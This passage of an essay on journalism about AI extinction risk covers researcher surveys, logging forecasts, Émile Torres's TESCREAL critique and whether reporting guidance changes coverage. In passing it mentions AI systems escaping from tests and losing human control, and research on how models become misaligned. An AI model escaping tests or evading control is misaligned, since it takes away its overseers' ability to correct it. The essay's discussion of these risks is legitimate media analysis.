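Even where experts are divided, as they are about extinction, a debate between one person who puts the risk at 50% and another who puts it at zero leaves out everyone in between. Davila Montenegro cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. An estimate like Hubinger's is therefore neither a fringe view nor a consensus, and journalists could make that clear by adding one sentence with the survey result. Readers can't use the survey to judge who is right, because these researchers have no proven skill at such forecasts.

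Reporters should also check that experts are talking about the same risk. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on the "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People could lose control of AI without going extinct, so someone might agree with Christiano and still reject Coxon's extinction warning.

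Reporters can also mislead the public by oversimplifying disagreements about regulation. The Reynolds Journalism Institute (RJI) criticizes reporters who cover AI as a "horse race" or an "arms race". When a story covers only whether the United States is ahead of China, any safety rule looks like a handicap. At a 2025 workshop for journalists, the policy researcher Scott Singer pointed out that China has the world's strictest compliance requirements for AI developers. A reporter who quotes a senator on the danger of falling behind could add that fact.

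### After the announcement

An outlet that reported Senator Bernie Sanders's promise of a bill to ban superintelligence owes its readers a later story on whether he introduced it and whether a committee took it up. Most of these updates need only a few lines. If the outlet kept a web page for each major bill, with the date of the next step at the top, reporters could post updates there without having to persuade editors that each one is a story. An amendment that changes what companies must do deserves a full article, including who asked for the change.

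Forecasts need follow-up too, and ordinary corrections don't provide it, because a newspaper that accurately quotes a forecast has made no error if the forecast later fails. Editors could keep a log of the forecasts they publish, with the exact wording and date, and return to each when it falls due. Hashim wrote in December 2024 that many people at AI companies expected AGI within two years. That period ends this month, and whether they were right depends heavily on how they define AGI. Coxon's warning that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 will raise the same difficulty unless reporters ask now what "out of control" would look like.

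Probabilities are harder to score. Humanity's survival until 2036 wouldn't refute Hubinger, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten. If humanity didn't survive, nobody would be left to check his forecast. Reporters can partly get around this by asking forecasters for smaller predictions with earlier dates, such as whether a model will escape from another test within a year. The log should include skeptics' forecasts too.

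### Torres's questions for journalists

In *The Media Is Failing Us*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) lists seven questions that anyone covering superintelligence or AI safety should be able to answer, ideally from memory. The first concerns "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres considers this the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley and says that its followers founded the leading AI companies to create a "cosmic posthuman utopia", and that profit became important only later. On this account, even a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted would probably lead to human extinction, because the utopia is meant for our posthuman successors.

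Reporters often ask what happens if companies lose control of AI but, as Torres points out, they rarely ask executives what they intend to do with it if they keep control. Torres notes that Amodei has written about people radically modifying their biology and even uploading their minds to computers. Voters might want a say in that, and a reporter can ask about it without accepting the rest of Torres's theory.

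Some of Torres's answers are contestable. The claim that every major company in the race emerged directly from this movement fits OpenAI and Anthropic far better than Meta, which began as a social network. Torres also says that an existential risk is essentially anything that would prevent the posthuman utopia. Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition covers events that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life, but it also covers extinction, which even people with no interest in colonizing space want to avoid. A journalist who relied only on Torres's definitions would misdescribe many of the people who worry about AI.

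Torres told readers about spending ten years in the movement and once being friends with Daniel Kokotajlo. A week later, in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) mentioned founding an institute to oppose TESCREAL and invited potential funders to get in touch. Outlets that quote Torres should mention the institute, just as they should mention who funds AI safety groups.

### Does guidance change coverage?

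Journalists had advice on covering AI before ChatGPT. A guide from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2021) recommended naming the particular algorithm or dataset rather than writing vaguely about "AI", as a reminder that people built the system and can be held accountable. In 2022 Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published a list of 18 pitfalls, drawn from more than 50 articles in major outlets, which included making flawed comparisons between AI and humans and leaving out a system's limitations. The list mainly addressed exaggerated claims about what AI could do, so it is less useful to a reporter covering a source's warning that an AI product might kill everyone.

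More guidance followed, including a UNESCO handbook for journalism teachers in 2023. B Cavello, who helped create a resource on AI for reporters, says in Siegel Endowment's *Raising the Bar on AI Reporting* that "journalists asked us for this stuff". Paul McNally, one of the experts quoted in the Journalism AI Library card, raises a newer problem. He thinks that journalists who use AI themselves have gone easy on it for fear of looking hypocritical.

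*When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025) describes the workshop where Singer spoke, which the Tarbell Center organized with the AI safety group FAR.AI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, discussed the state's RAISE Act and argued that states can't wait for federal rules. Hubinger presented research on how models become misaligned, ten months before his own estimate became news. Getting to know sources in advance helps reporters understand them, but it can make skeptical questions harder to ask. The organizers' account gives no evidence on whether any attendees wrote differently afterward.

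No study appears to have shown that any guidance has changed coverage of AI, though guidance has worked on other subjects. In 1987 Austrian specialists in suicide prevention gave the press guidelines on reporting suicides in the Vienna subway. Sensational reports largely stopped, and subway suicides and attempts fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of the year. But those guidelines covered one specific practice at a small number of newspapers. Advice to "avoid hype" is much vaguer, and two editors could run opposite headlines while both believing they were following it.

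A narrower rule would be easier to test. A newsroom could randomly choose half of its stories that contain a probability and require their editors to check for the source, the event, the date and the basis of the number. Outside readers who didn't know which stories had been checked could then count how many included all four, and a short quiz could test whether the audience understood them.
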